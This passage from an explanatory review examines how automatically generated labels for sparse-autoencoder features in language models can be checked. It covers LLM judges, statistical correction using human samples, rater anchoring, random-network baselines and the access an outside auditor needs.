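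### What separates the cases?

These studies differ too much to support a firm rule. In many of them, though, LLMs seem to do well when the instructions or evidence contain the basis for people's agreement, and badly when people rely on something else. Nakamura and colleagues made the codebook the only source of information for everyone. Beesetty's judge improved once it had the instructions that people had used. Native Tamil speakers use their lifetime of experience with the language to judge whether a sentence sounds right, and a definition of "acceptable" can't give an LLM that experience.

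A useful test of whether an LLM can replace human raters on a question is whether a careful stranger with the same page of instructions would give the same answer. Whether the question sounds subjective is a poor guide, because LLMs did about as well as untrained coders on several of the political science questions that call for interpretation, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric.

Many questions about feature labels could meet that standard. For example, an auditor can show raters five texts that don't activate the feature and ask whether the label would also describe them. This spells out the task and supplies the evidence, whereas "Does the label fit?" leaves raters to decide whether a broad label counts as fitting. Specialist concepts are harder, because recognising a bad label for a feature about contract law, for instance, may require knowledge that the excerpts don't contain.

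### Does an LLM prefer its own wording?

A judge might also favour labels written by the same model or a closely related one, regardless of how accurate the labels are. Khan and colleagues cite 2024 research that found this self-preference, and they took the lower of two judges' scores to limit its effect.

With two writers and two judges, an auditor can estimate the effect as

(A's score for A's texts − B's score for A's texts) − (A's score for B's texts − B's score for B's texts)

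The subtraction cancels out any difference in quality between the writers and any general leniency of a judge. Khan and colleagues report the four scores needed, each from 0 to 1, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For task descriptions, (0.73 − 0.67) − (0.85 − 0.90) = 0.11, which points to mild self-preference. For descriptions of single parts, (0.48 − 0.58) − (0.60 − 0.67) = −0.03, slightly the other way. With only 84 tasks, the 0.11 comes from about nine differing verdicts, and Khan and colleagues find no consistent favouritism. Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether judges favoured models from their own family in their health data and also found no favouritism, with differences of at most 0.035 standard deviations.

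Self-preference seems to be a smaller problem than shared errors in these two studies, but neither tested feature labels. A model that both writes and judges the labels, as with the Atlas library, can repeat a misreading even without self-preference.

### Errors that differ between methods

If an LLM judge overrates every labelling method by the same amount, a comparison of the methods is still fair. If its error depends on the method, the comparison can mislead. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had an LLM write explanations for film recommendations from different kinds of information. Then 216 people and 14 LLMs rated the explanations on six questions, each from 1 to 5.

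| What the writing LLM received | People's mean | LLM judges' mean | People minus LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, transparency as the goal | 3.63 | 3.55 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.03 |
| Lay reader and viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 | 0.02 |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 | 3.58 | −0.09 |
| The recommender's own reasoning path only | 3.12 | 2.61 | 0.51 |

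People and LLMs ranked different explanations first, but the top four are so close that this means little. The last row matters more. Both groups ranked its explanations last, but the gap between these and the people's favourite was 0.51 points in the people's ratings and 0.94 in the LLMs'. Someone who relied on the LLMs would correctly identify the worst explanations but overstate their disadvantage by more than 80%.

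The human ratings aren't an ideal standard either. Agreement between participants was very low, with alphas between 0.04 and 0.11, although averaging about 17 ratings per explanation reduces the noise. People's favourite explanations also came from an LLM that knew nothing about the user's tastes, so any tastes those explanations mentioned were invented, and neither people nor LLMs reliably noticed. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with these raters would therefore be an unreliable test of whether an explanation is true.

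Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found that an LLM judge's errors varied by model in a task closer to labelling. Five LLMs wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers, and both people and the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated them. Both ranked the same two models lowest, but people ranked GPT-5.1 first, while the judge ranked Qwen 3 first and GPT-5.1 third. The judge scored every model higher than people did, by 0.56 to 1.15 points on a five-point scale. The size of this overrating therefore differed by up to 0.59 points between models, about as much as the 0.57 points separating the best and worst models in people's ratings.

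Part of the unevenness may come from the samples, because the judge rated 712 interpretations per model and people rated only 12. The examples suggest that the judge and people also apply different standards. A speaker had said "oh my god, that's a lot", and one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't explicitly said so. For another excerpt, the judge gave full marks to a sentence that stayed close to the topic but that people found weak.

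A judge with this tendency would distort a comparison of feature labels. For the rejection letters, it might rate "the words 'regret' and 'unable to offer'" above "polite refusals" because the first label repeats words from the excerpts. A method that writes literal labels would score higher than one that names the underlying idea, even if people preferred the second method's labels.

### Correcting the LLM with a human sample

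An auditor can keep a biased judge and measure its bias. Suppose an LLM judges all 10,000 labels in a library and accepts 82%. People then audit a random sample of 400 and accept 71%, while the LLM accepts 80% of the same 400. On these labels the LLM is 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate for the library is

82% + (71% − 80%) = 73%

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a name that comes from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. In general, if *f*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the LLM accepts label *i*, *h*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when people accept it, *N* is the size of the library and *n* the size of the sample, the estimate is

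θ̂ = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>all</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>audited</sub> (*h*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>)

The first part is the LLM's acceptance rate for the whole library, and the second estimates the LLM's average error. If the sample is random, their sum is correct on average, however inaccurate the LLM is.

The corrected estimate is 2 points higher than the human raters' 71% because the LLM accepts 82% of the labels in the library but only 80% of those in the audited sample. This gap suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse labels than the library as a whole.

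Nakamura and colleagues use a version with weights like those in importance sampling, so auditors could oversample the labels on which LLMs disagree and still get an unbiased estimate.

### Why the gain in precision is often small

Without the LLM, the 400 human ratings would give 71% with a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points. The LLM's 82% covers the whole library and so has no sampling error, but the 9-point correction does. Its variance is

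(*d* − 0.09²) / 400

where *d* is the share of audited labels on which the LLM and people disagree. If they disagree on 11%, the margin is ±3.1 points. If they disagree on 29%, it is ±5.2, wider than with the human ratings alone. In this example, the simple correction narrows the margin only if they agree on more than about 79% of labels.

Auditors can avoid making the estimate worse by using only part of the LLM's information:

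θ̂ = *h̄* + λ(*F* − *f̄*)

Here *h̄* and *f̄* are the people's and the LLM's acceptance rates in the sample, and *F* is the LLM's rate for the library. With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the LLM. The best λ is the covariance of the two sets of answers divided by the variance of the LLM's. The variance of the estimate is then

σ<sub>h</sub>²(1 − *r*²) / *n*

where σ<sub>h</sub>² is the variance of the human answers and *r* is the correlation between the LLM's answers and people's. The LLM therefore makes 400 human ratings worth 400/(1 − *r*²). The table keeps the acceptance rates from the example and varies only how often the LLM and people agree on individual labels.

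| Agreement on the 400 labels | Cohen's kappa | Margin, simple correction | Margin, best λ | Human ratings needed for the same margin without the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.22 | ±5.2 | ±4.3 | 423 |
| 80% | 0.47 | ±4.3 | ±3.9 | 519 |
| 89% | 0.71 | ±3.1 | ±3.1 | 849 |
| 91% | 0.76 | ±2.8 | ±2.8 | 1,031 |

Khan and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.47 for the planned experiments. At that level of agreement, 10,000 LLM verdicts save only about 120 human ratings. The last row is the upper limit here, because an LLM that accepts 80% of labels when people accept 71% must disagree with them on at least 9%. Having the LLM judge more labels wouldn't help, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 human-rated labels.

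The benefit of adding an LLM judge grows quickly only when its agreement with human raters is very high. With the LLM, each human rating is worth 1.3 ratings without it at a correlation of 0.5, 2 at 0.7, and 5.3 at 0.9. An auditor could rate 100 labels first, estimate the correlation, and then decide whether to include the LLM.

When the LLM's errors differ between methods, each method needs its own sample of human ratings. Suppose the LLM accepts 82% of method A's labels and 78% of method B's, and these rates are 9 points too high for A and 1 point too high for B. The corrected figures are 73% and 77%, so B is ahead. Using A's correction for both would keep A ahead. Even with 400 audited labels per method and 89% agreement between the LLM and human raters, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±4.5 points, so B's 4-point lead would remain uncertain.

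The correction applies to the average, not to individual labels. In the row with 89% agreement, people reject 40 of the 320 audited labels that the LLM accepts. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 8,200 accepted labels across the library would be bad, and the corrected 73% doesn't show which ones. A user who looks up a single feature still depends on the LLM's verdict on its label.

The method also repeats any mistakes that people share, such as approving labels that are too broad. When some labels could reasonably be either accepted or rejected, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the acceptance rate as a range, counting every unclear case first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 67% of labels were clearly good and 12% unclear, the range would be 67% to 79%. They estimate the number of unclear cases from disagreement among LLMs, and correct that estimate with a human sample in the same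 way.

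## Could someone outside the developer check the explanations?

An outsider who has a list of labels and the texts behind them can check whether the two match, and several teams have done similar checks on models they didn't build. But most of these teams were testing explanations from their own pipelines, so they weren't independent of the explanations. Even fully independent raters could agree on good labels for a network that has learned nothing. Ruling that out requires experiments on the model, which take much more access than reading labels.

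### Three kinds of independence

Raters are independent if they gain nothing from a particular result. Evidence is independent if someone other than the pipeline's builders chooses the concepts and the inputs that raters see. Judgements are independent if raters reach them without first seeing an LLM's answer.

An audit can use independent raters and still let the developer choose what they see. Suppose a developer hires strangers with no stake in the answer and shows them the 20 excerpts that most strongly activate the invented refusal feature, with the label "formal business correspondence". The strangers will probably approve the label, because the developer's selection leaves out the invoices that do not activate the feature. If an outsider chose the excerpts, even the developer's own staff might find the error.

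Recent studies differ on all three points. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built DAFI, an LLM agent that investigates SAE features by choosing its own experiments. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced how image models recognise abstract ideas such as "angry" through concrete signs such as fire. Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's open labelling software, as part of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

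| | Liu and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people checked | Interpretations of 40 SAE features | Icons with their labels and word lists | Labels of 50 SAE features |
| Who rated | Two researchers with SAE experience | Human annotators | The project team |
| Who built the explanation method | The same team | The same team | EleutherAI |
| LLM text the raters saw | The interpretations, but not their scores | Word lists from GPT-5-nano | The labels |
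| Main result | Agreement with the LLM judge on 38 and 37 of 40 | Mean relevance of 3.86 out of 5 | 19 of 50 labels failed |

DAFI describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote "cute" and "lovely". An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scores the connection from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher passes. The two researchers saw neither these scores nor each other's ratings. Of the 40 features, one researcher disagreed with the judge's pass-or-fail decision on two and the other on three. The researchers therefore disagreed with each other on between one and five features, so their agreement was between 87.5% and 97.5%. The judge's agreement with them, 95.0% and 92.5%, is about what another person might have achieved.

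These figures may not hold for other features. On a larger set, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on only 80.4% of similar decisions. Either the researchers agreed with DeepSeek more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, or the 40 features were easier to judge. The agent also decides which words to probe and how strongly to change a feature, and it can revise its interpretation up to ten times until the scores pass. Raters who see only the final version can't tell how many other interpretations the agent tried. Liu and colleagues have released their code, and the main model and its SAEs are public, so another group could sample its own features and repeat the study.

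In the icon study, researchers from the University of Michigan, the Vector Institute and other institutions checked something less directly tied to the model. An LLM had listed the things visible in each icon, and annotators judged whether the icon suited its abstract label and whether ten listed things were visible. On average, they marked 0.68 of the ten as missing, compared with 8.36 when the list was random. Their rating of the icon's relevance to its label fell from 3.86 to 1.85 when the researchers paired icons and labels at random. The annotators were clearly not approving everything, although a random word list is easy to reject.

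This result supports the descriptions of the icons but not the feature labels, which Ding and colleagues assign afterwards by correlating each feature's activations with the words listed for each image. If most icons with fire are also orange, a feature that responds to orange could get the label "fire" even though every word list is correct. A human check of the features would need to show people images that contain one without the other.

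Parkhamchuk and Payne come closest to an outside audit, because other people built the model, the SAE and the labelling software. They still had an interest in the result, since they later built an agent to fix the failures they found. Guide Labs was the least independent, because it built the model, the concept library and the study that tested it.

### Would raters notice a false explanation?

High approval is reassuring only if raters would have rejected a bad explanation. An auditor can test this by planting errors. Rezaei and Krishnan did this in *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), using explanations of formulas instead of features. In their system, LLM agents study the cases that a simple prediction model gets wrong, then write a formula to correct the model and explain the formula in words. One task is to use the amounts of the ingredients in a test-tube mixture to predict how much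 protein it will produce.

To plant errors, they shuffled the names of the ingredients before giving the LLM the data. In one run, the LLM attributed the effect to a synergy between NAD and spermidine, as it had with the correct names, although the two columns contained data for folinic acid and HEPES. Two non-experts flagged 80 of 100 explanations from shuffled data as inconsistent with the true ingredients. Three LLM judges, working separately, each flagged between 55 and 69.

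People weren't necessarily better at this, because Rezaei and Krishnan don't say how they combined the two people's answers. If an error counted as caught when either person flagged it, two people who each independently caught 55% of the errors would together catch 1 − 0.45² = 80%. Each person might therefore have done no better than the weakest LLM judge.

Rezaei and Krishnan acknowledge that the people may also have flagged too many explanations. In a smaller version of the test, only three of five runs produced an explanation that contradicted the true ingredients. If 60 of the 100 explanations were false, at least 20 of the 80 flags were false alarms, and the judges' totals would be closer to the truth. Five runs are too few to settle this. Settling it would require knowing how often the same people flagged explanations with the correct names, which the study doesn't report.

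The rate of false alarms matters a great deal when an auditor estimates how many labels in a library are bad. Let *p* be the true share of bad labels, *s* the share of bad labels that raters flag, and *f* the share of good labels that they flag by mistake. The share they flag in total is

*F* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose raters flag 25% of a library's labels, and a test with planted errors shows that they catch 80% of bad ones. The table shows how the estimated share of bad labels changes with the false-alarm rate.

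| Good labels flagged by mistake | Estimated share of bad labels |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 8% |

An audit with planted errors should therefore include some labels already known to be good. It should also measure plausibility. When the three LLM judges rated ten of the explanations from shuffled data, their mean plausibility score was 2.4, compared with 3.9 for normal ones. Readability hardly changed, at 4.2 compared with 4.3, so an audit that measured only clarity would have missed the errors.

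Planted errors should resemble the mistakes that labelling pipelines really make, and a shuffled name is a crude one. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted the 19 failures they found among 50 labels:

| Type of failure | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the inputs, although the feature seems to be about what the model writes next | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

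Only the last group resembles a swapped name. One feature was labeled as detecting "short substrings", but it activates on tokens ending in "u". Planted errors should also include the more common kinds, especially labels that are slightly too broad.

The failure rate is 38% by the reviewers' five criteria, but 4% if only factual errors count. Another reviewer might have passed some of the long or broad labels. The 50 features were the first in one SAE, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, not a random sample. The order of features is usually arbitrary, so the first 50 may still be fairly typical of that SAE, but they don't represent other layers or models.

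An outsider who corrects a label can't rely on an automatic score to confirm the correction. On 27 features, human experts' explanations averaged 58.0% in detection scoring, while Delphi's averaged 85.1%. For one feature, Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human versions are more accurate but harder for an LLM to apply, because they include qualifications and describe weak activations. That is plausible, although the team was judging by its own criteria. Testing the feature on new texts containing "thus far" and "to date" would show directly whether the longer explanation is right.

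### When raters have already seen an LLM's answer

Anyone asked to approve a label has already read an LLM's opinion of what the feature means. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much such suggestions can influence people. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Some saw only the excerpt, and others also saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen.

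The table gives the average share of GPT-4's themes that the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to choose the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, including one in which annotators were told the suggestions came from AI. Annotators evidently followed them even with this disclosure. They worked no faster with suggestions but felt more confident, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before.

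Answers from people who saw an LLM's suggestions can't serve as an independent test of that LLM. They aren't necessarily worse, since the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have overlooked. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's answers against the unassisted majority, the average F1-score was 0.47. Against the assisted majority, the same answers scored 0.79. Unassisted annotators found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19.

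A judge from another developer might not avoid the problem. Llama 3.1 70B's themes matched GPT-4's more closely (F1-score of 0.62) than those of annotators who saw no suggestions (0.44). If GPT-4's suggestions move annotators towards its own answers, Llama will probably seem more accurate too.

Showing raters a suggested label also inflates their agreement with each other, because they have all seen the same answer. The Guide Labs study avoids this by having people name the concept before they see any label. An intruder test avoids it too.

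Raters may also consult an LLM on their own, and it is unclear how often they do this in studies of feature explanations. The effect on agreement could be considerable. Suppose people agree with each other on 70% of items and with an LLM on 70%. If 30% of their answers are copied from that LLM, and it always gives the same answer to the same item, measured human-LLM agreement becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%

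Two people's answers are certain to match only when both people copied, which happens on 9% of items, so human-human agreement rises only to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.7 = 73%. The LLM would seem to agree with people more than they agree with each other, even though it is no better than a person.

Supervised sessions would largely prevent copying. For remote raters, an auditor could include a few items on which the LLM is known to give an unusual wrong answer. If a rater repeats several of these answers, copying is a likely explanation.

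### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for chance findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for a similar failure in AI research, where a full analysis of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation.

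Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found this failure in SAE labelling. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on these networks, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller models.

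The probable reason is that a random network still processes the same word similarly each time. "Regret" always starts as the same list of numbers. The random layers scramble these numbers, but much of the resulting pattern stays the same from one sentence to the next. An SAE can therefore find a feature that activates on "regret", and an LLM can correctly label it "the word 'regret'". When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers, the scores fell to about chance.

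People would probably approve such a label with excellent agreement. Neither paper tested this, but human annotators in the BERT experiment described earlier found patterns for random directions about as often as for single coordinates. Better raters wouldn't help, because the label is true. It becomes misleading when a reader takes it as evidence of what the model has learned or how it reasons.

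The objection matters less for other uses. Someone who only wants to find texts containing "regret" can use the feature whether or not the network has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts studies of what people understand from its requirements, since these studies don't make claims about the model. Similar average scores also don't mean that the features of trained networks are artefacts. Heap and colleagues say some clearly come from learned computation, which the usual scores fail to detect.

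They did find a difference in how closely features are tied to single tokens. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub>

A feature that activates only on "regret" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it tended to stay low. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, because a feature that activates on a meaningless mixture of words also has high entropy. But an auditor can easily calculate it and report human approval separately for single-word features and the rest. If nearly all the approved labels belong to single-word features, the audit provides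 little evidence about what the model has learned.

### Tests that go beyond the labels

To address the random-network objection, the auditor can run the whole pipeline on a randomised copy of the model and mix its labels with those from the trained model, without telling raters which is which. If raters approve both equally often, their approval isn't evidence that the labels reflect what the model learned. Detecting small differences requires large samples. For example, if raters approve 80% of labels from the trained model and 70% from the random one, the audit needs about 290 labels from each for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

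One randomised copy might be unusual by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the real result with several. If none of *B* copies gives a result as good as the real one, the *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 copies are enough to reach 0.048. The paper notes that several tests of this kind take no more compute than running the model once, but testing SAE labels takes more because each random network needs its own SAE, and Heap and colleagues trained each of theirs on 100 million tokens. People would also have to rate 2,000 more labels if the audit included 100 from each of 20 copies. An auditor could use an automatic score for all 20 copies and human raters for only one or two.

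Interventions test whether a feature works as its explanation describes. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the SAE features of open models into "parcels" and gave each a function, such as "contradiction analysis". The team, led from Renmin University of China, found 270 parcels in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to a capability lowered the probability the model gave to the correct answer more than suppressing unrelated parcels did, so the drop wasn't simply the effect of any interference.

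Sun and colleagues also used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate a parcel most. These predictions were better than those made with descriptions from random groupings of features, from neurons or from keywords. Prediction on new texts is a good test of a description, but a random network could pass it with a feature that responds to the word "regret". The suppression test is harder for a random network to pass, because such a network predicts text so badly that it has hardly any correct answers for suppression to remove.

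Interventions also reveal things that raters can't find by reading. Among the features for which DAFI produced reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% had different input and output meanings. A label based only on activating texts would be incomplete for most of these features, even if many raters approved it.

Passing an intervention test doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one that works. Large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so switching off one may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which incompatible explanations all passed the same causal test, sometimes on random networks. It therefore recommends testing interventions against random baselines and reporting every explanation that fits the evidence.

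### What access does an outsider need?

| Question | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Do the labels fit the excerpts? | The full list of features, and labels and excerpts for a sample that the outsider draws |
| Would raters notice a false label? | The same material, with some labels that the outsider has altered |
| Do the labels predict activation on new texts? | A way to submit texts and read the features' activations |
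| Does a feature affect the output as claimed? | A way to change its activation and read the model's output |
| Would a random network get equally good labels? | The model's architecture, the mean and variance of its weights, the code and text for training the SAE, and enough computing power |

For some open models, an outsider can already do all of this. Pythia's developers have published its weights from before training, which gives auditors a random network. Neuronpedia lets people test their own prompts on many features and change the features' activations in a web browser, so small checks don't need special hardware.

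With a closed model, the outsider depends on the developer for every row of the table. The developer could keep the weights private by running the outsider's texts and interventions on its own computers and returning the results. It could also label a randomised copy of the model with the same pipeline. The outsider should choose the features, the texts and the random seeds. The developer should hand over the complete list of labels before learning which features the outsider has picked, so that it can't improve their labels first.

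Under this arrangement, the outsider still cannot confirm that the activations came from the model that customers use. Repeating some texts under different names would catch careless or inconsistent answers, but not a developer that consistently ran a different version. To check for that, the outsider would need to compare the tested model's outputs with those of the public service, or have supervised access to the system.
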